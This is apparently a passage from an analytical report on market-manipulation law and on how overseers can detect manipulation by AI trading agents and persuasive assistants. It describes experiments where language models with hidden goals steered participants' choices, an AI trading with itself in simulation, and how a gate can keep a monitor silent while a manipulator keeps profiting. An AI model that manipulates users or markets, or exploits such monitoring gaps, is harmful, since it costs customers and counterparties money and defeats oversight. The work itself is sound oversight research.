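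Testing the search that produced the list gives a different result. The search stopped producing manipulation once the trader's orders no longer moved the price. It had therefore selected manipulative orders because of their effect on the price, although neither the finished trader nor Mizuta aimed for that effect. The same could be true of an assistant whose training favoured whatever wording came before a sale. An overseer who tested only the finished system would find a habit but no purpose, even though the assistant's customers would receive the same twelve messages.

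## Should the effect on the market decide instead?

An intent test would clear Mizuta's trader, which pushed up a price without predicting anything. An *effect test* treats conduct as manipulation if it distorts, or is likely to distort, a price or a person's decision, so it could catch this trader. The overseer would not have to work out what an AI system was aiming at, but would have to know what the price or the decision would have been without the conduct. In 2018 the CFTC lost a major case because it could not prove that a price was wrong, even though the trader had plainly wanted to move it.

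### The bids that moved a settlement rate

The case concerned Don Wilson and his trading firm, DRW, which in 2010 started to buy a new futures contract on interest rates. The buyer agreed to pay a fixed rate for several years and to receive a rate that moved with the market. Every afternoon a clearing house set a settlement rate, the contract's official price. If the rate had risen since the day before, sellers paid cash to buyers, and if it had fallen, buyers paid sellers.

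DRW noticed that these daily payments favoured the buyer. Suppose interest rates are equally likely to rise to 4% or fall to 2%, and the buyer gains $1 million in the first case and loses $1 million in the second. After a rise, the buyer can invest the $1 million at 4% and earn $40,000 a year. After a fall, the buyer can borrow $1 million at 2%, which costs $20,000 a year. On average, the buyer is $10,000 a year better off. Ordinary interest-rate swaps included a correction that removed this advantage, but the new contract had no such correction. When nobody was bidding for the new contract, the clearing house still used the rate on ordinary swaps to set its official price. DRW concluded that this price was too low.

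Few people traded the contract. The clearing house took into account any bids made in the last 15 minutes before settlement, so DRW regularly bid in those minutes during 2011. It offered more than the rate on ordinary swaps but less than it thought the contract was worth. The settlement rate rose, and the sellers had to pay DRW on the contracts it already held. The CFTC put the firm's profit at $20 million or more. In *Decision in DRW Makes It Even Harder For The CFTC*, Goelman, a former director of enforcement at the CFTC, describes Wilson's efforts to move the price as both admitted and successful.

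Under the older American ban on price manipulation, the CFTC traditionally has to prove four things:

1. The trader was able to influence the price.
2. The trader specifically intended to create an artificial price.
3. The price was artificial.
4. The trader caused it to be artificial.

The traditional test therefore requires both intent and effect. In DRW's case, the CFTC argued that a price is artificial whenever somebody trades in order to influence it. Judge Richard Sullivan rejected this argument, which would have made the separate requirement of an artificial price redundant, as the law firm Skadden (2018) explained in a client note. He also found that DRW had a legitimate economic reason for its bids. Anyone who thought they were too high could have accepted one, and DRW would have had to trade at that rate. The charge of attempted manipulation also failed, because DRW had wanted to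 move the rate towards a level it considered fair.

The ruling conflicted with several CFTC settlements. In those cases, according to Skadden, the agency had treated trading meant to affect a settlement price as attempted manipulation even if the trader was also hedging. The CFTC did not appeal, as A&O Shearman's *CFTC Declines To Appeal Ruling* reported, so no higher court has reviewed Sullivan's reasoning. That reasoning also doesn't apply to the newer fraud provision that prosecutors used against Phillips.

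Sullivan was probably right on these facts. DRW's bids looked like banging the close, and its existing contracts were a linked position, but a rule that punished the firm would have protected a mistake in the official price. However, DRW had an unusual advantage in court over a trader who merely feels that a share is cheap, because it could show with arithmetic why the price was too low.

### Adding harm to intent

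Fletcher thinks the CFTC lost because it never explained how DRW had hurt the market. She still allows that real trades can be manipulative, and would ask first about the trader's intent and then about two kinds of harm.

The first is harm to efficiency, which occurs when trades make it harder for the market to reach an accurate price. Fletcher identifies three warning conditions: the trader dominates the market, the market is volatile, or the market is illiquid, so even modest orders move the price. Any one of them may justify a closer investigation or a statistical analysis of the price. Her example of domination is Amaranth's gas trading. In the last four minutes of one closing period, the fund sold 99% of the futures it had built up, according to a summary of her article by CAIA, an association for investment professionals.

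These conditions can't settle a case alone. DRW was often the only serious bidder in a market where hardly anybody traded, so at least two of the three conditions were met, and the CFTC still could not show that the price was wrong. The conditions are more useful for deciding which trading to investigate. A firm with a thousand trading agents could, for instance, examine any series of orders that made up more than a quarter of the trading in the last ten minutes of the day.

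Fletcher's second kind of harm is harm to integrity, which she defines as an unjust transfer of wealth. She wants to protect traders from someone who creates market conditions that improperly reduce their chance of success, but not from ordinary risk. In the earlier example, a trader bought 1,000 shares before the close and collected £50,000 on a contract. The other party lost that money because of the trader's purchases, which is a harm even if the share price recovered the next morning.

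The word "improperly" is hard to apply. The sellers of DRW's contract also paid because of DRW's own bids. Whether that was unjust depends on whether they had been underpaying before, which depends on what the contract was worth. The integrity test therefore doesn't avoid the baseline problem, though it does draw attention to a victim whom a share price chart would not show.

Fletcher requires both intent and harm, so her approach would condemn fewer trades than an intent test would, and it would also clear Mizuta's trader. She later took a different view of algorithms in *Deterring Algorithmic Manipulation* (Fletcher, 2021), arguing that the law's failure to punish manipulation by algorithms encourages people to hide their misdeeds behind them. She urges lawmakers to stop requiring a guilty state of mind in such cases. She also doubts that making algorithms more transparent, the remedy many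 other scholars prefer, would solve the problem.

### Which harms should count?

Market prices help investors decide where to put money, and liquidity lets people get rid of risks cheaply. Kyle and Viswanathan (2008), in *How to Define Illegal Price Manipulation*, would call a strategy illegal only if the trader intends to pursue a scheme that damages both price accuracy and liquidity. This protects people who trade on good research, because their orders make prices more accurate even though they reduce liquidity by making dealers more cautious. Kyle and Viswanathan keep intent in the definition because they accept, in a passage that Ledgerwood and Carpenter quote, that a legal scheme and an illegal one may look identical from outside.

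Fox and colleagues consider this definition too narrow, since a strategy might do great damage to liquidity while improving prices slightly, or the reverse. They ask four questions about a trading strategy. Can it be distinguished in principle from acceptable trading, and does it cause social harm? Does it fit the ordinary meaning of "manipulation"? Can it make money often enough to matter? And could regulators ban it and do more good than harm, given the useful trading the ban would deter?

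Their answers depend on how the manipulator makes money. In their earlier example, where buying moved the price further than selling did, the manipulator made $2,000 and left the price at about $10.50 instead of $10. The dealers who took the other side lost that $2,000. They may lose again when other traders realize there was no news and sell to them until the price returns to $10. If the two losses add up to $4,000 and other investors trade 200,000 shares in the meantime, the dealers need an extra 2 cents on every share to break even.

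Everyone then pays more to trade, including people who research companies, so there is less research and prices become less accurate in the long run. Fox and colleagues think this harm usually matters more than the distorted price. Few companies will make a bad investment because their share price was wrong for an hour, but a price that stays wrong until the next few earnings reports can do more damage.

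A trader with a linked position causes a different kind of harm. The dealers have no reason to expect a loss, because the trader's purchases and later sales affect the price equally. The distortion is also brief. Fox and colleagues therefore find little damage to liquidity or to the usefulness of share prices, and locate the harm in contracts that refer to market prices. Gulf & Western's chairman could have protected the company by agreeing to pay Boesky the average price over a whole day, but such contracts cover hundreds of trillions of dollars, and it would be expensive for every party to guard against manipulation separately.

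Zhang (2019) describes the harm to someone who uses such contracts as protection. An airline may buy a contract that pays out when fuel prices rise. If other traders manipulate the official price at settlement, the payout no longer matches what the airline has to pay for fuel. Zhang adds that manipulators can create shortages or surpluses of the commodity itself.

If Fox and colleagues are right about linked positions, banging the close might fall outside Kyle and Viswanathan's definition, because it does not reduce liquidity. The definition would then exclude the clearest cases of open-market manipulation, which is a good reason to count harm to the people on the other side of a contract separately from harm to the market. The same choice arises with the savings assistant, because one unsuitable sale has no measurable effect on the savings bond market but may cost the customer a lot.

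Fox and colleagues propose that regulators penalise anyone who holds a linked position and buys just before the moment when the price determines that position's value, without needing emails or confessions as evidence. Purpose still matters to their definition, and they would not want to punish someone who profited from a price movement by accident. But they think buying at exactly that moment for another reason would be so unlikely that the timing can stand in for evidence of purpose.

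### A European rule with a defence

The European Union has gone further towards an effect test. Under Article 12 of its Market Abuse Regulation, which has applied since 2016, a trade or an order is manipulation if it gives false or misleading signals about supply, demand or price, or secures the price at an abnormal or artificial level, or is likely to do either. The regulator doesn't have to prove what the trader wanted. The EU's highest court held in 2011, under an earlier version of the rule, that the price does not have to stay abnormal for any minimum time. The EU AI Act's ban on manipulating people similarly covers some systems that have the effect of distorting behaviour, whether or not that was their objective.

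Traders have a defence under Article 12 if they can show both that they had legitimate reasons and that they followed an accepted market practice. Purpose therefore still matters, but the trader has to prove that it was legitimate, whereas an American regulator would have to prove that it was improper. This could make a large difference to a firm that uses AI. Suppose its agent buys heavily before the close, the price jumps, and nobody can explain why the agent bought. The firm would benefit from that ignorance under an intent test, but would have no defence under the European rule.

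The second half of the defence is narrow. An "accepted market practice" is one that a national regulator has formally approved, and regulators have approved very few, mainly arrangements in which a broker trades a company's shares to keep the market liquid. A pension fund that pushes up a price by buying a million shares could not rely on one. It would have to argue that its purchases sent no misleading signal and that the resulting price was not abnormal, because it really wanted the shares. Its reason for buying is therefore likely to come up well before the defence is considered.

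A separate EU directive on criminal penalties requires member states to make market manipulation a crime at least in serious cases, and only if the offender acted intentionally. So a regulator can fine a firm for the effect of its trades, but a prosecutor seeking a prison sentence must also prove that the person acted intentionally.

Lawmakers had trouble keeping purpose out of the definition long before this. In *The Doctrinal Quandary of Manipulative Practices in Securities Markets*, Dolgopolov argues that artificial pricing is the essence of manipulation. He describes a 1913 report in which a committee of the US Congress complained that manipulation had the effect of preventing the New York Stock Exchange from reflecting the real value of securities. Yet the law the committee proposed would have banned trading *for the purpose* of creating a misleading appearance or influencing prices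 artificially.

### When the rules allow every step

Avraham Eisenberg argued in his defense that the rules of Mango Markets, a trading platform, had permitted everything he did. The platform ran on software and lent users cryptocurrency against the value of their positions there. In October 2022, Eisenberg opened two accounts and used them to take opposite sides of a bet on MNGO, the platform's own token. He then bought large quantities of MNGO on three other platforms. The price rose, one of his accounts showed a big gain, and he borrowed against it. He then sold the MNGO, which lowered the price and produced a gain in the other account, and borrowed against that too.

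By the end he had borrowed more than $100 million, nearly everything on the platform, according to WilmerHale's *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases*. The rules did not formally require him to repay it. Four days later on Twitter, he called what he had done a "highly profitable trading strategy" and insisted that his actions on the open market were legal.

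A New York jury convicted Eisenberg of wire fraud, commodities fraud and commodities manipulation, but in May 2025 the judge overturned all three convictions. The judge acquitted him of wire fraud because prosecutors had not shown that he told the platform anything false. They had argued that he implicitly promised his collateral was genuine, but Mango had no rule against manipulation and set no conditions that such a promise could refer to. The judge found that Eisenberg had manipulated the price of MNGO, but overturned the two commodities convictions because prosecutors had brought the case in New York without enough evidence that the crimes took place there.

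The platform's rules helped Eisenberg against a charge that required a lie, but they did not make his trading lawful. As WilmerHale points out, the judge assessed the purchases on the other three platforms by their impact on the wider market, which Mango's rules could not define. The manipulation charge still required intent, so the ruling does not adopt a test based on effect alone. But it does weaken the defence, which operators of AI agents may be tempted to use, that an agent took only permitted actions. A firm's list of permitted actions can show that the agent obeyed the firm, but people outside the firm never agreed to that list and may bear the losses.

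### Large orders and honest hedgers

Like an intent test, an effect test must avoid penalising the pension fund whose large order pushes up a price. The economist Craig Pirrong defines manipulation partly by its effect, but accepts that people who trade for profit can move prices in ways that improve the use of resources. He therefore requires the conduct to push the price away from its competitive level, or further from it if competition was already imperfect, and he also requires the conduct to be intentional. Suppose two traders each push a share from £100 to £104. One knows of a new product that makes the share worth £104, and the other has no new information about its value. Only the second has distorted the price, even though both moved it by the same amount.

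Honest traders who need to buy at a sensitive moment are harder to protect. WilmerHale describes the case of Mark Johnson, who ran currency trading at a large international bank. In December 2011 a client ordered about £2.25 billion from the bank, to be paid for in dollars at the official 3 p.m. exchange rate. The bank had to obtain the pounds, and it bought £1.2 billion of them in the six minutes before 3 p.m. The pound reached its highest point of the day at 3 p.m., so the client paid a high rate. The bank made about $7 million. An appeals court later overturned Johnson's fraud conviction because the Supreme Court had rejected the legal theory behind it.

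Any dealer who promises pounds at the 3 p.m. rate has a linked position, since a higher rate means a higher payment from the client. The dealer also has a good reason to buy just before 3 p.m., because buying earlier would mean gambling on where the rate ends up. The rule that Fox and colleagues propose would treat that timing as suspicious, although the dealer would have chosen it deliberately to avoid that risk. An overseer can still look for signs that a dealer went beyond hedging, without guessing at motives. Johnson's traders bought more pounds than the client had ordered, and the bank then sold the extra pounds to other customers. An overseer could compare the quantity an agent bought with the quantity it had promised to deliver, and investigate any difference.

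### Attempts that fail

A strict effect test doesn't cover manipulation that fails. If Phillips had given up when the rate stood at 12.51, his option would have paid nothing that night, and he would have done nothing wrong under such a test. Fletcher accepts this consequence. According to CAIA, she thinks that pursuing harmless failed attempts wastes resources and may disturb the market more than the attempts did, and that the law should let traders with losing strategies lose.

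That argument is more persuasive about a person than about an AI system. A trader who loses money on a bad scheme may well give up, but a firm may run the same agent in a hundred markets, and a scheme that fails in a busy market may succeed in a quiet one. A system that is still learning may also improve on its failed attempts. The European wording solves part of the problem by covering trades that are *likely* to distort a price. But that means predicting an effect instead of measuring it, and people will disagree about how likely the distortion was.

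Pirrong has argued that large fines and damages after the fact are the most efficient way to deter manipulation in futures markets. He prefers them to position limits, which cap how much any trader may hold, because limits also restrict people who use the market to reduce their risks. In AI oversight terms, he would rather punish what a detector finds than rely on a gate that blocks actions in advance. Punishment after the fact works only if someone can find the harm and measure it.

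### The price nobody saw

Such a figure requires a baseline, which nobody can observe directly. Fox and colleagues discuss a type of bond that its owner can exchange for a fixed value of shares, however low the share price has fallen. Suppose the bond can be exchanged for $250,000 of shares and the share price is $10. The owner borrows 50,000 shares and sells them for an average of $7.50 each, or $375,000, driving the price down to $5. At that price, the bond converts into 50,000 shares, so the owner uses them to repay the loan and keeps $375,000 in place of a bond worth $250,000.

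Pierre Hillion and Theo Vermaelen studied 467 of these bonds, issued by 261 companies between 1994 and 1998. The companies' shares lost an average of 34% in the following year, and the return was negative in 85% of cases. Hillion and Vermaelen saw this as evidence that bondholders were selling aggressively. But a company that agrees to such terms may have had no other way to borrow, and its shares might have fallen without any manipulation, so we can't tell how much of the 34% loss manipulation caused.

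The baseline is easier to estimate when a price change quickly reverses. Fox and colleagues cite research by Mark Carhart and others on stock funds. On the last day of a quarter, when many investors check performance, the funds' returns beat the S&P 500 by 0.5 to 2 percentage points, then trailed it the next day. Company news would not repeatedly raise prices on the last day of a quarter and lower them a day later, so the reversal suggests how much of the gain was artificial. It is weaker evidence about any single fund on any single day, because ordinary price changes could easily be as large.

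Reversals also don't help if real news arrives soon afterwards. The rand kept strengthening after Phillips stopped buying it, so most of the effect of his trades couldn't be seen in its later price. In the case of the savings assistant, there may be no price movement to reverse, because the customer buys one bond once and her money stays in it for five years.

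## Can an overseer measure what an AI system's outputs do to a user or a market?

An overseer could compare what the savings customer chose with what she would have chosen otherwise, but this comparison is harder to interpret for a person than for a share. Pushing a share's price away from what the share is worth distorts the price, but there is no equivalent figure for what a woman with £20,000 ought to buy. Good advice also changes people's minds. An honest adviser who persuades every customer to move idle cash out of a current account has a larger effect than a dishonest one who sells a few unsuitable bonds.

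### Choosing a baseline for a person

Suppose 45 out of 100 customers buy the bond after talking to the assistant, and 10 would have bought it if they had never used an AI system. Against that baseline, the assistant's effect is 35 percentage points. But some of the 35 additional buyers may have learned something useful about inflation and be better off with the bond than with cash. Customers would also have done different things without AI. One might have used a search engine, and another might have met a salesperson who earned the same commission.

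A *neutral assistant*, meaning the same assistant without the commission, is a closer comparison. If 30 customers would have bought the bond from it, the commission accounts for 15 points. Qiu and Mei's formula for commercial influence uses this comparison. However, somebody has to decide what counts as neutral, since even an honest assistant must mention one product first. If both versions learned to favour bonds in training, the comparison also misses that effect.

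The third possible baseline is what the user wanted before. It matters most for recommender systems, which choose the videos or articles people see and can change their tastes over months. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, measure the change by valuing the same items twice. Let xₜ be the item a user picks at time t and uₜ the user's preferences by then, both written as lists of numbers, so that xₜ · uₜ is the item's value to the user. The measure is

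D = Σ E[xₜ · uₜ − xₜ · uₜˢᵃᶠᵉ],

where uₜˢᵃᶠᵉ stands for preferences that the overseer has no reason to worry about. One version uses the preferences the user started with. Another uses those the user would have developed with a recommender that showed items at random. Suppose a user now values an angry political video at 8. If the user's original preferences would have put it at 2, and preferences formed by random videos would have put it at 3, the gaps are 6 and 5. Large gaps are a reason to investigate.

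Carroll and colleagues tested the measure on simulated users, whose true preferences they knew. Users with certain tastes behaved more predictably, which made them easier to keep engaged. A recommender trained to maximise long-run engagement pushed users towards those tastes. It scored 7.49 for engagement, compared with 5.71 for a recommender that considered only the next choice. But its items scored −0.08 by the users' original preferences, compared with 1.99 for the other recommender's items. A third recommender, trained to do well by current, original and random-feed preferences together, scored lower for engagement, at 5.28, but higher by original preferences, at 6.21.

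A real overseer would have to infer preferences from what people click. The researchers built a model that did this, and it ranked the recommenders correctly but was much less accurate about the size of the problem. The recommender that maximised long-run engagement scored −1.09 when measured against the preferences users would have formed if shown random items, but the model estimated its score at 2.05.

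Both versions of the measure can also flag harmless changes. The version that uses original preferences as its baseline would flag a customer who changes her mind after learning about inflation. Carroll and colleagues call this baseline "very crude" and don't want recommenders to keep people's tastes fixed. The random baseline allows for change, but a random feed also influences people, and few would choose one. Someone learning the guitar, for example, would make little progress with random videos.

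Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, object that neither baseline separates welcome changes from unwelcome ones. They would ask people about their *meta-preferences*, or preferences about their own preferences. One author dislikes mushrooms but wishes he liked them, because he feels he is missing out. If a recommender gradually won him over with mushroom recipes, he would welcome the change, but the measure based on original preferences would still count it as a shift. People also care how their preferences change, so Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, distinguish permissible preference change from manipulation.

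An overseer could apply this idea to the savings assistant by showing buyers the whole record afterwards, including the commission and the question the assistant never asked. If 12 of the 45 buyers said they would now choose differently, that would be evidence of steering. But a buyer who has locked up her money for five years has a reason to say she is happy, and one who regrets the purchase may have been unlucky with interest rates. Ashton and Franklin propose asking for consent before a recommendation changes someone's preferences, much as film ratings warn viewers. They admit that a system could get round this by first changing the person's meta-preferences, though they don't know how easy that would be.

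For an assistant that earns commission, the best first step is probably to compare it with a neutral version, because the operator can build one and run both. Asking informed buyers then helps to show whether the extra sales were unwelcome.

### An effect too small to see in one conversation

Suppose half of customers choose the bond after talking to the neutral assistant, and the commission raises this to 52%. An overseer who assigns customers to the two versions at random will see some difference by luck alone. With n customers in each group and a share p choosing the bond, the typical size of that chance difference is

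√(2p(1 − p) / n).

By the usual standards, a test should raise a false alert at most 5% of the time when there is no effect, and should detect a real effect 80% of the time. For that, the real difference δ has to be about 2.8 times the typical chance difference. Rearranging gives

n ≈ 16 p(1 − p) / δ².

Detecting a rise from 50% to 52% requires 16 × 0.25 / 0.02², or 10,000 customers in each group. Halving the effect to one point would quadruple the number to 40,000. Unlike the earlier test of the assistant's intent, this test needs real customers making real decisions.

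In a trial of that size, about 5,200 people would buy from the commissioned assistant and 5,000 from the neutral one, but nobody could tell which 200 purchases were the extra ones. If the commissioned assistant put nobody off buying, there would be about a 4% chance that one of its buyers, picked at random, had made an extra purchase. If a reviewer read that buyer's transcript and concluded that she would have bought the bond anyway, the reviewer would usually be right. Among a million customers, the same effect would produce 20,000 extra sales, worth £400 million if each of those buyers invested £20,000.

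An average also may not show who is affected. A rise of two points could mean a rise of 20 points among a tenth of customers, perhaps those who find finance confusing, and no change among the rest. An overseer who suspected this in advance could test that tenth separately with only about 100 people in each group. The average change could be zero if the assistant pushed some customers towards the bond and as many others away from it.

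### Google DeepMind's experiments

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, reports nine such experiments on Gemini 3 Pro, with 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India. Each participant considered a public policy, a choice between two fictitious investment funds or a choice between two fictitious health supplements. Participants gave their opinion on a scale from 0 to 100 before and after receiving information.

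About a third of participants read the information on cards. The others talked to the model for at least five exchanges. In one version, the model had a hidden goal, such as promoting the riskier fund, and was told not to deceive the participant or invent information. In the other, it was also told to use specific manipulative techniques. The cards favoured one side too, so the experiments compare a one-sided conversation with one-sided reading, not with balanced advice.

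| Result | Cards | AI with a hidden goal | AI told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched sides on a policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Switched to the other fund | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Switched to the other supplement | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Became much surer of the fund they already preferred | 17% | 42% | 49% |
| Became much surer of the supplement they already preferred | 58% | 50% | 59% |

The first three rows cover people who initially opposed the side that the model or the cards favoured, and the last two cover people who were initially neutral or supported it.

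The model changed many participants' minds about the funds, but that choice involved imaginary money. Participants could then risk part of a bonus, £1 in the UK, on their chosen strategy. The share who did so rose only from 52% with the cards to 62% with the manipulative model. On policies, neither version of the model clearly increased donations to a campaign group.

These results depend heavily on the baseline. The manipulative model made 49% of people much surer in the last fund comparison and 59% in the supplement comparison, yet the researchers report a large effect for funds and almost none for supplements. This is because the cards alone had already made 58% much surer about the supplement. The supplement cards were written as reviews from a focus group, while the fund cards gave analysts' opinions, and people may have found the reviews more convincing.

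Akbulut and colleagues also counted manipulative techniques in the policy conversations, such as appeals to fear and false urgency. Using a language model to detect them, they found at least one technique in 30.3% of responses from the AI told to manipulate and in 8.8% from the AI that only had a hidden goal. Yet the two versions persuaded similar shares of people to switch sides, 49% and 46% respectively. The researchers conclude that using more manipulative techniques does not necessarily make a model more successful.

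That conclusion is reasonable, but the comparison could have missed a moderate difference. Each group had roughly 500 people who could switch sides, and by the formula above, a test of that size reliably detects only differences of about nine percentage points or more. The instructions to manipulate had a detectable effect in some other comparisons, including how many people became much surer of their fund.

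People were less likely to change their minds when the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to do so when it maligned a group of people or cast doubt on other sources of information. These are only correlations. A model may appeal to guilt because the person is already resisting, and that resistance would then explain both the appeal and its failure. The language model that counted the techniques was also much less accurate on borderline examples than on clear ones.

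The savings assistant resembles the version with a hidden goal and no instructions to manipulate. Counting manipulative phrases would make that version look much safer than the one instructed to manipulate, even though it changed nearly as many minds about policies. But measuring changed minds can't replace counting phrases, because a good argument may have persuaded some of those people, which is why Akbulut and colleagues call their measure *persuasive* efficacy. Results from one country also may not apply in another, since participants in India differed from those in the UK and the US on most measures.

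### What the EU's AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act turns some of these questions into law. Under Article 5(1)(a), which has applied since 2 February 2025 according to Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*, a guide from the German regulator, companies may not sell or use certain manipulative AI systems. The ban applies only if all four of these conditions hold:

1. A company places the AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
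2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques have the objective or the effect of materially distorting people's behaviour. They must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, and lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
4. The decision causes someone significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

A company that breaks the ban risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

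Under the European Commission's 2025 *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, an AI system can be "purposefully" manipulative even if no one intended the manipulation. A system can fall under the ban because it learned manipulative techniques from its training data, or because the people who rated its answers approved of those techniques. Manipulation that is "merely incidental" is exempt if the provider took suitable precautions against any significant harm that was reasonably likely.

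The third condition can be met by an objective of the provider, the company using the system or the system itself, or by an effect alone. The effect need not have happened yet if there is good reason to think it likely, as under the EU's market abuse rules. The European Commission expects regulators to draw on scientific knowledge and on information about how a system affects people in real life, so an operator's own trials could become evidence against it. The guidelines also cite the consumer law principle that accurate information can mislead if its presentation distorts the decision, which fits the savings assistant well.

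The third condition needs a baseline, and the guidelines suggest two. One passage compares what people did with what they would have done without the manipulative techniques, which is close to using a neutral assistant as the baseline. Another compares it with what they might have done if they had been fully aware of the influences on them, which is closer to asking an informed buyer. The two baselines could give different answers, since a customer might buy the bond from a neutral assistant but refuse it, out of annoyance, on learning about the commission.

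The fourth condition would probably protect the savings assistant's operator if it did business in the EU. The European Commission counts financial loss as harm and considers how many people a system affects, how vulnerable they are and how long the harm lasts. But the effect on each individual must be significant. An assistant that costs each of 20,000 customers £100 causes £2 million of harm and may still fall outside the ban. EU consumer law has no such threshold, so it may be more useful against small losses spread over many people. The ban also excludes lawful persuasion, which is open about its aims and gives people accurate, relevant information that helps them decide freely.

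These readings could change, because the guidelines are not binding and the EU's Court of Justice has the final word (European Commission, *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices*, 2025). Lawmakers added two bans to Article 5 in July 2026, according to a law firm's summary (Abreu Advogados, *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI*, 2026). The bans took effect on 2 December and cover AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026). Neither ban deals with steering people's choices.

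### The market without the agent

One way to estimate the baseline for a trading agent is to work out how far orders of the same size as the agent's usually move the price. A common rule of thumb is

price change ≈ σ √(Q / V),

where σ is the share's typical daily price movement, Q is the quantity the agent buys and V is the total quantity traded that day. Suppose a £100 share typically moves by 2% a day and the agent buys 4% of the day's volume. The estimated effect is 2% × √0.04, or 0.4%, which is 40p. If the share closed at £101, the baseline would be about £100.60.

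One day's trading can't confirm such an estimate. If price movements are spread evenly over a trading day of eight and a half hours, the price typically moves by about 0.28% in the last ten minutes. A rise of at least 0.4% would happen by chance on about one day in 13. If the agent bought in the same way on 20 days, most of the random movements would cancel out, and an average rise of 0.4% would be easy to detect.

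The rule of thumb assumes that other traders respond to the agent's orders as they have, on average, responded to large orders in the past. If many of them follow trends, the agent may have moved the price further than the rule predicts. If they recognise that the agent has no special information, it may have moved the price less. The agent's timing can also mislead the overseer, because an agent that tends to buy when good news is already pushing the price up will seem to have caused the whole rise. A firm could deal with the timing problem by switching its agent off on randomly chosen days and comparing closing prices, but a regulator reviewing past trades can't run that test.

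Another method is to replay the day without the agent. An exchange records every order, so an overseer with access to those records can delete the agent's orders and match the rest again. Suppose sellers are offering 1,000 shares at £101 and another 1,000 at £102. The agent buys the first 1,000. Another trader then buys the second 1,000, and the share closes at £102. In the replay, the other trader buys at £101, so the agent seems to have raised the closing price by £1.

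That answer is correct only if everybody else would have placed the same orders without the agent, and an overseer can't tell from the order record whether they would have. The record would be the same if the other trader had bought only because the agent's purchase raised the price. In that case, without the agent there would have been no more trades, the share would have closed at £100, and the agent's effect was £2. The record would also be the same if a third trader had been about to buy the shares at £101 and gave up when the agent took them. Without the agent, the third trader would then have bought those shares, the other trader would still have paid £102, and the agent had no effect.

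An overseer can replace the recorded orders with simulated traders who respond to what happens, as Mizuta's did. Removing the agent will then change the price much more if the overseer makes these traders follow trends strongly than if they trade only on the share's value. Both versions might reproduce an ordinary day's prices fairly well, so a better check is to use the simulator to predict closing prices on days when the firm had switched its agent off, and compare the predictions with the actual prices. The overseer would have to repeat this check as other firms changed their trading agents.

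## What does reviewing the whole sequence catch that checking each step misses?

An overseer who can't replay a market without its trading agent can still search the agent's orders for patterns that manipulators leave. Nandi and colleagues tested how much better this search works when orders are examined together. In their simulated market, a scripted trader places six orders to buy 10 lots each at the same price. The orders look like heavy demand, so others raise the prices they quote. The trader then sells two lots at the higher price and cancels what remains of the six orders. In the next round it does the same in the other direction.

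This market normally has about 10 lots available at the best price. One conduct rule flags a trader who cancels a single order of at least three times that size after trading on the other side. Another flags cancelled orders at three or more different prices. Neither rule flagged any of the 40 test runs, because each order was small and all six were at the same price. A rule that flagged cancelled orders totaling 30 lots or more caught all 40.

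A gate that tested each order separately also let all six through, and the trader made exactly as much money as with no gate. Capping the trader's unfilled orders at a combined 20 lots turned an average profit of 22 into a loss of 26, where one unit is the smallest possible price change on one lot.

### When zero alerts prove nothing

With the cap switched on, the number of runs that the adding-up rule flagged fell from 40 to zero. Nandi and colleagues prove that this would have happened whatever the trader did, so the drop alone doesn't show that the cap succeeded. If d is the normal quantity at the best price, the gate rejects any order that would take the trader's waiting total above m × d, and the detector raises an alert if the total reaches k × d.

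When the gate admits the trader's last order, the total is at most m × d. After that it can only fall, because an order shrinks when part of it trades and disappears when the trader cancels it. So if

m < k,

the total never reaches the alert level. In the experiment m was 2 and k was 3, which means that the trader could have at most 20 lots waiting while the detector needed 30.

A broken detector would also have raised no alerts. To find out whether a detector works, a firm has to switch off the gate in a simulator and run patterns the detector should catch. An operator of a savings assistant could also mistake a lack of alerts for evidence that its monitor works. If a filter blocks the fourth mention of the bond in any conversation, a monitor set to raise an alert at the fifth will never raise one, however the assistant uses the first three.

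The trader can also keep profiting from the prices it moves without triggering any alerts. In the main test, the researchers chose how the simulated market reacted to large orders. When they instead used reactions fitted to real trading in Intel and Microsoft shares, the cap still prevented every alert, but the trader kept about half of its gains from moving the price.

In the same simulator, the language model Claude Sonnet 5.5 was told to offer both to buy and to sell. Without a gate, it traded with itself in 10 of 30 sessions. With a gate it never did, because the gate rejected any order that would have matched one of the model's own. A one-sentence reminder about conduct, with no gate, reduced the number to 2 of 30, and only that reduction reflects a change in how the model traded.

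### What the extra checks cost

The gates reduced the quantity that Sonnet both bought and sold by about 15%. The cap on its total orders caused little of this. Of the 89 orders the gates rejected, only 9 broke the cap, while 63 would have put Sonnet's orders at a third price on the same side of the market, which a separate limit forbade. A stricter cap can restrict trading much more. When Nandi and colleagues lowered the cap from 20 lots to 10, it shut two large, legitimate scripted traders out of the market almost entirely.

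A detector that reviews whole trading sessions can also flag legitimate trading. The researchers trained one on examples because an automated search had found strategies that the fixed rules never flagged in the main tests. The detector uses seven features of a session, such as the share of displayed orders that the trader cancelled. It caught all 2,400 test sessions that used the strategies from the search. It also flagged 15 of 100 sessions by a large, legitimate trader that often replaced its orders, but none of 400 sessions by other legitimate traders. Combining the detector with the fixed rules and a simple ratio of orders to trades raised the number of false alerts from 15 to 23 without catching anything more.

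The perfect detection rate is weak evidence that the detector would catch unfamiliar kinds of manipulation. The test strategies came from the same family as those in the training data, and they all shared a trading habit that the legitimate traders lacked. The detector relied on that habit more than anything else. The simulated market also had only one product and one account under review, so the experiment doesn't measure how well the detector would work on a busy exchange.

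Knowing who profited from the price movements would not have solved the problem. When the market's reactions were fitted to Microsoft, one patient, legitimate trader gained more from the price movements than any strategy the search found.

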